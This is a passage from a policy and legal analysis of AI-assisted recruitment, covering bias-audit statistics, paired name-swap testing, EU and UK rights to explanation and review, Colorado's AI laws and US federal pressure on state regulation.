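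Missing answers can reverse which sex appears to be disadvantaged. Suppose the employer's system passed 130 of the 500 applicants who did not state their sex, and that half of these 500 were women. If all 130 were men, the selection rates would be 34.4% for men and 14.7% for women, an impact ratio of 0.43 for women. If all 130 were women, the rates would be 24% for men and 32% for women, an impact ratio of 0.75 for men. The truth is probably somewhere between, but the auditor cannot tell where from the known data. New York's rule would require the auditor to report that 500 applicants did not state their sex, but not to report this range of possible results.

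An auditor can guess sex or ethnicity from names and addresses, but the guesses will sometimes be wrong, and random errors tend to make two groups look more alike than they are. Asking applicants directly and keeping their answers from recruiters is usually better, though some applicants will reasonably doubt that the answers will stay hidden. An employer might also prefer not to collect evidence that could be used against it, but Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* reports that data on race and sex can help either side in a discrimination case.

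### The choice of threshold

If the tool gives scores, someone has to decide how high a score earns an interview. Here is an invented example with 1,000 men and 1,000 women:

| Score needed for an interview | Men who pass | Women who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| Above 70 | 250 | 200 | 0.80 |
| Above 85 | 70 | 30 | 0.43 |

New York's calculation for scoring tools uses only the median, so the published ratio would be 1.00. But an employer that interviewed only the hundred highest-scoring candidates would interview more than twice as many men as women.

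This pattern could arise without any general tendency to underrate women. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) found that people in groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to receive less extreme scores, so they are likely to be under-represented when someone selects by score. A system trained on data from few women may be unable to tell a strong female candidate from an average one, and so give both a middling score. Better data might help. Either way, an auditor should calculate the ratio at the threshold the employer uses and at a few others nearby.

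The threshold also affects which mistakes the system makes. A higher one generally lets through fewer unqualified people but rejects more who are qualified. Bad hires harm the employer, but wrongful rejections mostly harm the applicants, so an employer with forty posts and plenty of good candidates has little reason to worry about false negatives. The employer could equalise selection rates by setting different thresholds for men and women, but it would then treat people with the same score differently, and US federal law forbids such thresholds for employment tests.

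### Changing only the name

Group comparisons cannot show whether a system reacts to an applicant's sex or to something else in the CV. To find out, a tester can run a paired test, which compares the results for two copies of an application that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as the name. Researchers tested human employers this way long before AI, by sending them matched applications.

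It is especially useful for language models, which read the whole CV instead of a fixed list of fields. Deleting the box marked "sex" does not stop a model from using a first name or membership of a women's football club. The employer usually cannot inspect how the model weighs these signals, and before deployment it has no record of real decisions to audit. A model's answer may also change with small changes in the instructions, or between two identical requests. A careful test would go roughly as follows:

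1. The tester collects CVs that resemble those of real applicants and makes matched copies, changing the name and any pronouns.
2. The tester uses many names for each group, because a single name can also suggest age, class or religion.
3. The tester runs each copy several times in a separate session, with the same model, settings and instructions that the employer will use. If the system ranks applicants together, the tester also varies their order.
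4. The tester submits some identical copies, to find out how often the result changes for no reason at all.
5. The tester compares the results within each pair and repeats the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

Suppose the tester submits 500 CVs, once under a man's name and once under a woman's. Both copies pass in 120 cases and both fail in 280. In 65 cases only the man's copy passes, and in 35 only the woman's does. The selection rates are 37% for men's names and 31% for women's, so the impact ratio is 0.84, which meets the four-fifths guideline. But the paired results are strong evidence that the model favours men's names. If the name made no difference, the 100 pairs with different results should split about evenly. The usual test for paired data gives z = (65 − 35) ÷ √(65 + 35) = 3.0, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance less than once in three hundred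 tests.

A good result on a paired test does not rule out bias. If the model marks people down for career breaks, both copies of a CV with a break will score badly and the test will show no difference, but women who have taken time off to care for children will still lose out. Some characteristics are also hard to change in isolation. Moving a graduation date back by twenty years to suggest an older applicant leaves a twenty-year gap in the work history, and if the tester invents jobs to fill it, the two copies also differ in experience. Paired tests therefore work best alongside comparisons of real applicants, which can reveal the effect of career breaks but cannot isolate the effect of names.

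### Who chooses the measure

Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues also decline to recommend which of their three conditions to relax. A statistician can calculate the consequences of each choice but cannot say how many good applicants an employer may reject to avoid one bad hire.

New York City legislators and officials decided which groups count and that employers must publish selection rates. Federal officials chose the four-fifths figure, which is convenient but does not follow from any theory of fairness. The auditor decides whether to leave out a very small group. The provider often chooses what the system learns to predict, such as whom past recruiters hired or how long those people stayed. The employer makes most of the remaining decisions, including what "qualified" means, where to set the threshold and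 which mistakes to tolerate.

It makes sense for the employer to define the job, since it knows the work, but it is a poor judge of how to distribute the harm from mistakes because it bears only some of it. A regulator could leave the job definition to the employer but require it to publish its threshold, the selection rates at that threshold and an estimate of how many qualified people it rejects in each group. The employer would still choose the threshold, but outsiders could see and criticise its choice. Applicants have no part in any of these decisions, and a rejected applicant cannot learn from even a complete set of figures whether the system was wrong to reject her.

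## The case for rights to object and to a remedy

A screening system can meet every benchmark in a bias audit and still reject good applicants because it misreads their individual records. It may treat two years of work abroad as a gap in employment, or fail to recognise a degree from an unfamiliar university. No legislator would think to ban such mistakes, and an auditor comparing groups would probably miss them. An applicant who is told why she was rejected can often spot the mistake at once, because she knows her own history. Her objection may also help other applicants, because an employer that learns of one misread degree can check for others.

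The other argument for a right to object is that someone who stands to lose a livelihood should be able to answer the case against her, however many errors come to light. This is why courts and public bodies in many countries have to give people a hearing. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, calls the right to contest a decision the "apex" of the tools that EU law gives people against automated decisions. He argues that it means more than having a human step in or making a general protest at the result. If he is right, an employer has to engage with an applicant's reasons.

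Both arguments assume that the applicant knows the employer used AI, understands the decision, and has the time and perhaps the legal help to challenge it. They also assume that her objection reaches a reviewer who can change the result. Losses at each of these steps compound quickly. As an invented example, suppose half of the wrongly rejected applicants learn about the AI, half of those get a usable explanation, a fifth of those object, and reviewers correct half of the errors put to them. The procedure would then correct one wrongful rejection in forty.

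Reviewing objections also costs money. The employer with forty posts rejects 1,960 people. If one in ten objects and each review takes half an hour, the reviews will take nearly a hundred hours. In about the same time, staff could have spent three minutes on each of the two thousand applications at the start. An employer might fairly complain about the extra work, but it is also a reason to have staff read the applications in the first place.

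### Finding out about the software

Suppose the applicant receives a rejection email that gives no reasons. When the employer collected her data, the GDPR required it to tell her about any decision-making covered by Article 22, which concerns decisions that software makes alone. If a recruiter made the final choice from a ranked list, the employer had to give her only a general account of why it was using her data, and that account might not have mentioned AI.

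The AI Act will close much of this gap. It requires deployers to inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a summary of deployers' duties. The duty takes effect in December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules for recruitment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the deployer should also mention the right to an explanation, but recitals only guide interpretation. Neither law expressly requires the employer to repeat any of this in the rejection email, and few applicants will remember a paragraph in a privacy notice from two months earlier.

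### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the GDPR's own examples is "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". An organisation may make such decisions only in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
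- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

In all three cases, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

The employer would probably rely on the first exception. The EU's data protection regulators accept in their guidelines that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. Two thousand would probably not be enough, since recruiters could read them in a few weeks. Consent is also a weak basis, because applicants who want the job may not feel free to refuse.

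In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected the argument that a company avoids Article 22 if its software only produces a score and somebody else makes the decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency to explain, it told her the score and outlined its methods. It refused to disclose the individual factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

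The Court held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and its effects are legal or similarly significant. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed the woman an explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

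On this reasoning, an employer whose recruiters open only the hundred highest-ranked applications has probably let the software reject the other nineteen hundred. The answer is less clear if recruiters sometimes choose people with low scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the Court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court did not say how much less influence would still count as "strongly".

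The Court also described Article 22 as "a prohibition in principle", which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. Although the article is worded as a personal right, it therefore works partly as a use ban with exceptions, and a data protection authority can enforce it even if no applicant objects.

### What the employer must explain

If software alone rejected the applicant, she can use her right of access under Article 15 of the GDPR to ask how it reached the result. The CJEU set out what she should receive in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good.

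The Court held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result in their own case. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

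An employer might tell a rejected applicant that one more year of experience would have earned her an interview. This explanation works well if there is a fixed pass mark. If applicants are ranked, her result also depends on the others, so the same CV might succeed in March and fail in June. A useful explanation would then have to give the score of the last person who got through, as well as the factors that lowered her own score.

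If the employer or its supplier objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court held that national laws may not refuse access by default whenever a trade secret is at stake. This is a sensible compromise, but the applicant may have to trust an official to check whether the explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted her to be able to check it herself, using the formula and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same method.

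If a recruiter took a real part in the decision, this right may not apply. The applicant would then need Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies even if a person made the final choice, though other laws may restrict it. AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to limit Article 86's practical effect. That seems too pessimistic for hiring, where a recruiter usually takes some part in the decision.

The more immediate problem is that the right will be of little use to job applicants until December 2027. When the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, it told member states in a slide presentation, *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), that provisions such as Article 86 would "not yet have practical effect" during the delay.

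### Asking a person to look again

With an explanation, the applicant can point out that the software misread her two years abroad and ask for human review. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, guidance for people who work with personal data, says the reviewer should consider all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. The recruiter should therefore do more than confirm that the system gave her 54 points.

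However, the GDPR guarantees this review only for decisions based solely on automated processing. If a recruiter spent a few minutes on her application, she may have no right to another review, even if the recruiter was wrong. Article 86 provides only for an explanation. Some AI companies require a review in their usage policies, but that duty is owed to the company, so she cannot insist on it.

Timing is another weakness. The GDPR gives the employer a month to respond to her request, or up to three months in complicated cases, and the employer does not have to keep a post open in the meantime. It may also ask the recruiter who approved the original shortlist to conduct the review. A better rule would let an applicant object before the employer fills the last post, and would have someone new read her application without seeing the score.

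### Complaining to a regulator or a court

If the employer refuses to reconsider, the applicant can complain to her data protection authority free of charge. The authority can order the employer to comply. If the authority rejects her complaint, she can ask a court to review that decision in full. This can take years. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, the authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and the CJEU ruled in December 2023.

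A person can win in court and still wait years for a remedy. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not given an adequate explanation, and the ruling became final. When the woman tried to enforce it, Vienna's city council refused because it considered that the company had done enough, although the company had given her nothing further. She went back to court, and that court asked the CJEU for guidance. More than five years after the first judgment, she had established what kind of explanation she was entitled to, but her case still had to return to the court in Vienna.

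Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to a second regulator, the market surveillance authority. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants do not need a specific interest in the matter, so a trade union could complain on behalf of applicants who are afraid to. But the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* only requires the authority to take the complaint "into account" in its work and handle it under its own procedures, so the applicant is not guaranteed a decision on her case.

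She may also have trouble finding the right authority. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Under the amended Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it can act on complaints about them, while national authorities remain responsible for most employers. She might therefore have to complain to the AI Office about the software and to a national authority about the employer's use of it. When the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable, only a limited number of member states had told the Commission whom to contact.

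The right to complain has applied since August 2026, but few of the Act's rules bind employers until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. An applicant could already complain if an employer used software to read her emotions at interview, because the Act's ban on this is in force. She would have no comparable complaint under the Act if CV-ranking software misjudged her. Even after December 2027, a system could meet all the Act's requirements and still be wrong about her.

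The applicant can also sue the employer directly, under the GDPR or discrimination law. *Recital 170* of the AI Act states that existing laws "already provide effective remedies", but the two credit cases suggest that these remedies are less effective than that. Evidence may also disappear before a case ends. Once the high-risk rules apply, deployers must keep a system's logs for at least six months, but both women's cases took much longer.

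### Who pays, and for what harm

An applicant who wins in court is unlikely to get the job. In 1984 the CJEU ruled on the case of two women whom a German prison had refused to hire because of their sex. It held that EU equality law did not oblige the prison to hire them, but that if a country chose compensation as the remedy, the amount had to be adequate. The German court had thought it could award one of the women only her travel expenses of 7.20 marks.

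Article 82 of the GDPR provides for compensation for financial loss and for other harm, such as distress. The applicant has to prove that she suffered harm and that a breach of the GDPR caused it. She does not have to prove that the employer was at fault; to escape liability, the employer has to prove that it was not responsible. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a breach alone is not enough, though the harm does not have to be serious. In 2025 it accepted that anger or annoyance can count as harm, in a case about a bank that had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person.

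Lost wages are much harder to recover. Even if the software wrongly rejected the applicant, she might have failed at interview or lost the post to someone better. If she would have had a one in five chance of being hired, she cannot show that she would probably have got the job without the error. Only some national courts compensate people for a lost chance.

Discrimination law makes part of the proof easier. If the applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The CJEU held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no automatic right to learn whom the employer hired or why, but that a court may count the employer's silence against it. These rules would not help an applicant whom the software rejected because of an error unrelated to her sex, age or another protected characteristic.

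In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of a case that would become easier to win. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

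The EU has adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes damage to property or data used only for work. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. These are the harms a rejected job applicant is most likely to suffer. If she were diagnosed with depression, she could try to claim, but she would have to convince a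 court that misreading a CV made the software unsafe, which would be hard.

### Rules in Britain and in American lending

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to send "adverse-action notices" to people they refuse.

| | EU, Article 22 | UK, 2025 Act | US credit notices |
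|---|---|---|---|
| Is a fully automated refusal allowed? | Only under an exception | Yes, with safeguards; stricter rules for sensitive data | Yes |
| What triggers the protection? | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Any refusal of credit, whoever or whatever made it |
| When does the person get reasons? | On request | The organisation must provide information about the decision | Within 30 days of a completed application, or on request |
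| Is there a right to human review? | Yes | Yes | No |

A British employer can let software reject applicants without showing that this is necessary, so protection depends more on applicants objecting. But British law explicitly requires human involvement to be meaningful, which should stop an employer from avoiding the rules by having a recruiter approve a list unread. The government could weaken or strengthen this protection without a new Act, because it can use regulations to change what counts as meaningful.

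The American notice requirement does not depend on how automated a decision was. A lender must give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. The applicant learns of her rights when she needs them. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can dispute errors in it, but the lender does not have to reconsider the refusal.

American employers have a similar duty only if they use a report from an outside agency, such as a background check. They must then give the applicant a copy before rejecting her, which is better timing than Article 22 provides. A general rule for hiring could combine this timing with a European right to human review.

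The EU has instead been considering whether to loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision, so the employer would not be barred from using it just because its recruiters could have read two thousand applications themselves.

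Member states seem to have resisted the change. The digital rights network EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council's draft compromise appeared to have dropped it, and welcomed the removal. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported that by June the proposal was moving to the European Parliament, which could still try to restore the Commission's wording.

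## The case for relying on existing law

An employer that turns a woman away because of her sex breaks the law in Europe and the United States, whether a recruiter or a ranking program makes the choice. One view is that existing law gives applicants most of the protection they need, and that legislators should not add duties until courts and regulators have found a gap. In April 2023 four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. Later that year one of them, the Federal Trade Commission, used its general power over unfair business practices to bar the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years.

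The British government took this view in a 2023 white paper, which left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new statute for the time being. The scholar Adam Thierer has argued since 2014 for "permissionless innovation", in which people may try a new technology until someone shows that it does serious harm. Frank Easterbrook, a judge and law professor, argued in 1996 that courts would handle the internet better with general rules on property and contract than with a special law. The Trump administration, the US Chamber of Commerce and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have opposed new state duties, partly for different reasons.

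Advance duties burden small firms most, which is one reason to hold back from imposing them. An assessment that costs $20,000 adds $10 per application for an employer with two thousand applicants, and $400 for an employer with fifty. Legal definitions of the technology also become outdated. Colorado's legislators regulated "artificial intelligence" in 2024 and switched to "automated decision-making technology" two years later, in a law that has to exclude calculators and spell-checkers by name. Discrimination law avoids this problem because it applies to how the employer treated the applicant, whatever tool the employer used.

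Delaying deployment also harms people. Recruiters with two thousand applications may stop reading after three hundred, and software that reads them all could find good candidates in the rest. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the software judges people at least as well as the recruiters do, which is one of the things a test before deployment would check.

The argument assumes that courts can apply old concepts to new software fairly quickly, that regulators have the staff and the will to act, and that people can get evidence. The last assumption is the weakest. A rejected applicant sees just her own result, so only the employer or its supplier can compare the results for men and women. Existing law also does little to protect an American applicant if software misreads her two years abroad, since US employers may generally reject people for bad reasons as long as the law does not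 forbid those reasons.

### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado was the first US state to pass a broad AI law, but repealed it before it took effect. According to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to guard against "algorithmic discrimination". A deployer that completed a list of tasks, including an impact assessment, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. The duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026.

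Governor Jared Polis, who had signed the law, came to worry about its cost and called a special session in August 2025. KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025) reported that legislators could not agree on changes. They only postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 the US Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against the law, and a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. The replacement then passed by 57 votes to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate, according to LawFuel, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

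| | 2024 law (never applied) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing law |
| Deployer's tests | Risk programme, impact assessment, annual review | None |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required; a prominent public notice is enough |
| After a refusal | Correction of data; appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Account of the system's role within 30 days; correction of data; human review if commercially reasonable |
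| Discrimination the deployer discovers | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No duty to report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to correct the breach |

Colorado therefore dropped the tests and kept the objection route. The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers a CV ranker that affects who gets an interview, but not a tool that recruiters use solely to summarise applications. A rejected applicant may ask for review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". This standard is demanding, and an employer with 1,960 rejections will probably argue that meeting it for everyone who asks is not commercially reasonable.

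The law also makes existing discrimination law easier to use. A court hearing a discrimination claim must divide the fault between the employer and the software firm, and neither may use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. An employer cannot defend itself by showing that it sent all the required notices. These provisions address a weakness of the older law, which legislators wrote with one decision-maker in mind.

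Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far Colorado retreated. Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026), in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe a much narrower law, written in response to complaints from industry and the federal government. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes a shift in focus from the technology to its results. The first reading fits the law's text better, because a law focused on results would presumably require someone to measure them. The new law requires employers to keep records for three years but not to calculate selection rates.

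Enforcement will also be limited. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra two-fifths of one employee. That money has to cover AI-assisted decisions in fields including employment, housing, lending and education. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts penalties at up to $20,000 per violation, and that threat may still encourage some compliance.

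The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027 and published an interim draft in October. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that this promise does not bind future decisions. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, points out that California's own rules on automated decisions also begin on 1 January 2027, with very different thresholds for who must comply. An employer hiring in both states will have to work out both sets of rules, the kind of burden opponents of state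 laws complain about.

### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump made that complaint national policy on 11 December 2025. His executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", to state laws that reach beyond state borders, and to laws that put "ideological bias" into models. Colorado's 2024 law is the only one it singles out.

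An executive order cannot repeal a state law. This one tells federal officials to put pressure on the states by several routes:

- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws, and states on the list lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allows.
- Other agencies consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.
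- The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission explains when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".
- White House advisers draft a bill for Congress to override conflicting state laws, leaving alone those on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI.

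On 24 April 2026, the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026). A senior Justice Department lawyer said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". That could happen if an employer equalised selection rates between groups with different shares of qualified people. But if the system learned from managers who underrated women, correcting its scores would make them more accurate.

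The text of the 2024 law also undermines the claim that it forced models into new falsehoods. IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* explains that the law defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" differential treatment or impact, so it covered only results that other laws already forbade. This supports the view that the law was redundant. An employer already had to avoid those results, and the 2024 law added a duty to look for them.

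Federal pressure worked in Colorado, at least in part. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the rewrite to worries about overregulation, which it says are reflected in the federal campaign and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. A federal proposal in July 2026 still cited Colorado's first law, two months after its repeal, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

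Minnesota's ban on AI nudification has so far survived a legal challenge from xAI. The law took effect on 1 August 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the Justice Department supported the challenge. On 4 September the court refused to block the law, and xAI appealed. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling does little to settle whether such bans are constitutional.

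### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

The EU's amendment of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment by sixteen months, to December 2027, and those for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, late guidance and national authorities that had not yet been set up. Without standards, a software firm would have had to guess what counted as adequate accuracy, for example, and might have had to redo the work later. The European Commission gave similar reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025.

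Companies may fairly complain about a deadline that arrives before the instructions, but the fault lay largely with the public bodies that were late. For that reason, and because the amendment keeps the duties themselves, the amendment is weak support for the view that existing law is enough. For sixteen months, however, European applicants will have to rely mostly on existing law.

Some changes are permanent. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. This is unfortunate where the safeguard is a recruiter who is meant to notice the software's mistakes. The exemption for older systems also covers a whole type and model, not just the copies already sold. A supplier that lawfully sells one copy of a CV ranker before December 2027 can still sell new copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk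 requirements, provided that the design does not change significantly. This rewards suppliers for launching early and then leaving the product alone, even if an improvement would make it fairer.

### What the duties might cost

Nobody has been able to measure what these duties cost, because neither Colorado's first law nor the EU's high-risk rules has applied, so the published figures are forecasts. Colorado's budget director expected the 2024 law to cost the state government $2.5 million to $5 million a year, and Polis put it at up to $6 million, according to Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect*. Neither figure includes private employers' costs.

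The European Commission estimated in 2021 that a provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, into compliance with the proposed AI Act, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. Its consultants had listed the tasks that each duty required and priced the staff time. The same year, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, forecast that it would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small firm with one high-risk system.

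Much of the gap for a single firm comes from the quality management system, the written procedures for how a company designs and checks its product. The Commission's consultants thought that building one from nothing could cost up to €330,000, but expected many firms to have one already. Mueller's estimate for a small firm assumed that it had none. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study objected that his total also applied the costs of high-risk systems far too widely. The 2026 amendment partly addresses his concern by letting all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified version that the Act had reserved for the smallest.

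An employer that only buys a ranker would face different costs. The Commission estimated that human oversight would cost each user of a high-risk system €5,000 to €8,000 a year. Spread over forty posts, that is €125 to €200 per hire, which is hard to call prohibitive.

Evidence on innovation is indirect. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* records technology firms' warnings that companies would avoid Colorado, but the repeal means these warnings will not be tested. The closest comparison is privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022) and found that the GDPR drove out about a third of them and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Advocates of restraint are right to take this large effect seriously, but free apps that depend on users' data are a poor guide to software that employers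 pay for, and some of the lost apps may have had little value.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

The argument is weakest where it relies on disparate impact, a legal ground of discrimination based on unequal results, without proof of intent. This ground matters more when software makes the decisions than when people do, because there may be no intent to prove. A recruiter may reveal a prejudice in an email, but an employer that buys software to rank applicants and never checks its results probably didn't intend to treat women differently.

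In April 2025 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws to the extent that they rest on disparate impact. The EEOC then told its staff to close, by the end of September, pending complaints based solely on disparate impact. In 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further, concluding that disparate-impact liability under Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law, is unconstitutional. In the same year, the administration attacked a state law on AI discrimination and withdrew federal enforcement of the older rule that might have replaced it. These positions are consistent in that the administration objects to liability for unequal results under any law. But the administration can't be counted among those who trust existing law to deal with biased software.

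Defenders of existing law can reply that a president cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and applicants can still sue after filing a complaint with the EEOC, as some have done over software sold by the supplier Workday. State law also remains, and Colorado's new act expressly preserves it. This reply is correct for now, because the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds federal agencies but not courts. But if courts adopted its reasoning, private disparate impact suits under Title VII would fail, and similar state laws would be open to challenge.

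Private suits are a poor substitute for an agency that can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court. An applicant generally has only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file her complaint, and by then she may not know that software ranked her, let alone how other women fared. Starting in January, Colorado's notices will help applicants find out about the software. Her lawyer will still need selection rates to show how other women fared, and the annual review that Colorado repealed might have recorded some.

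## Can a breach of a ban be recognised and punished?

An applicant who suspects that an EU employer's software read her emotions needs less evidence than one who suspects sex discrimination. She doesn't need selection rates, because the practice is illegal whatever its results. But someone still has to notice the software, persuade a regulator that it does what the ban forbids, and impose a penalty that the company cannot ignore, and companies have escaped at each of these stages.

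### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave the judgement to whoever applies them. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard. A driver doing 49 in thick fog obeys the rule but probably breaches the standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

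The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work is close to a rule. An inspector has to establish that the software used biometric data to infer an emotion in a workplace, but not how much anyone suffered. A supplier can avoid the ban by analysing a transcript instead of the candidate's voice. A standard against "unfair psychological assessment" would cover both products, but employers could not be sure whether an ordinary personality questionnaire was legal.

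The ban on manipulation relies on a standard, since it applies only if the harm is "significant". The Commission's guidelines on the bans list factors such as how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is, but do not set their relative weight. A chatbot that tricks a pensioner out of €40,000 surely causes significant harm. The case is less clear if a chatbot tricks 10,000 people into paying €40 each for something they did not want. Each victim loses little, but together they lose €400,000, and the ban also covers harm to groups, so two regulators could reasonably disagree. Legislators could have set a threshold, say €1,000 per victim, but swindlers would then have stayed just below it.

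In its May 2026 review of the bans, the European Commission concluded that the Act may already prohibit AI systems intended for scams, such as a faked video of a relative asking for money, if the financial harm is significant and there is a plausible causal link between the system and the harm. It gave no figure for significant harm and plans to watch how national authorities interpret the requirement. Standards often become clear this way, but only after authorities have decided some cases.

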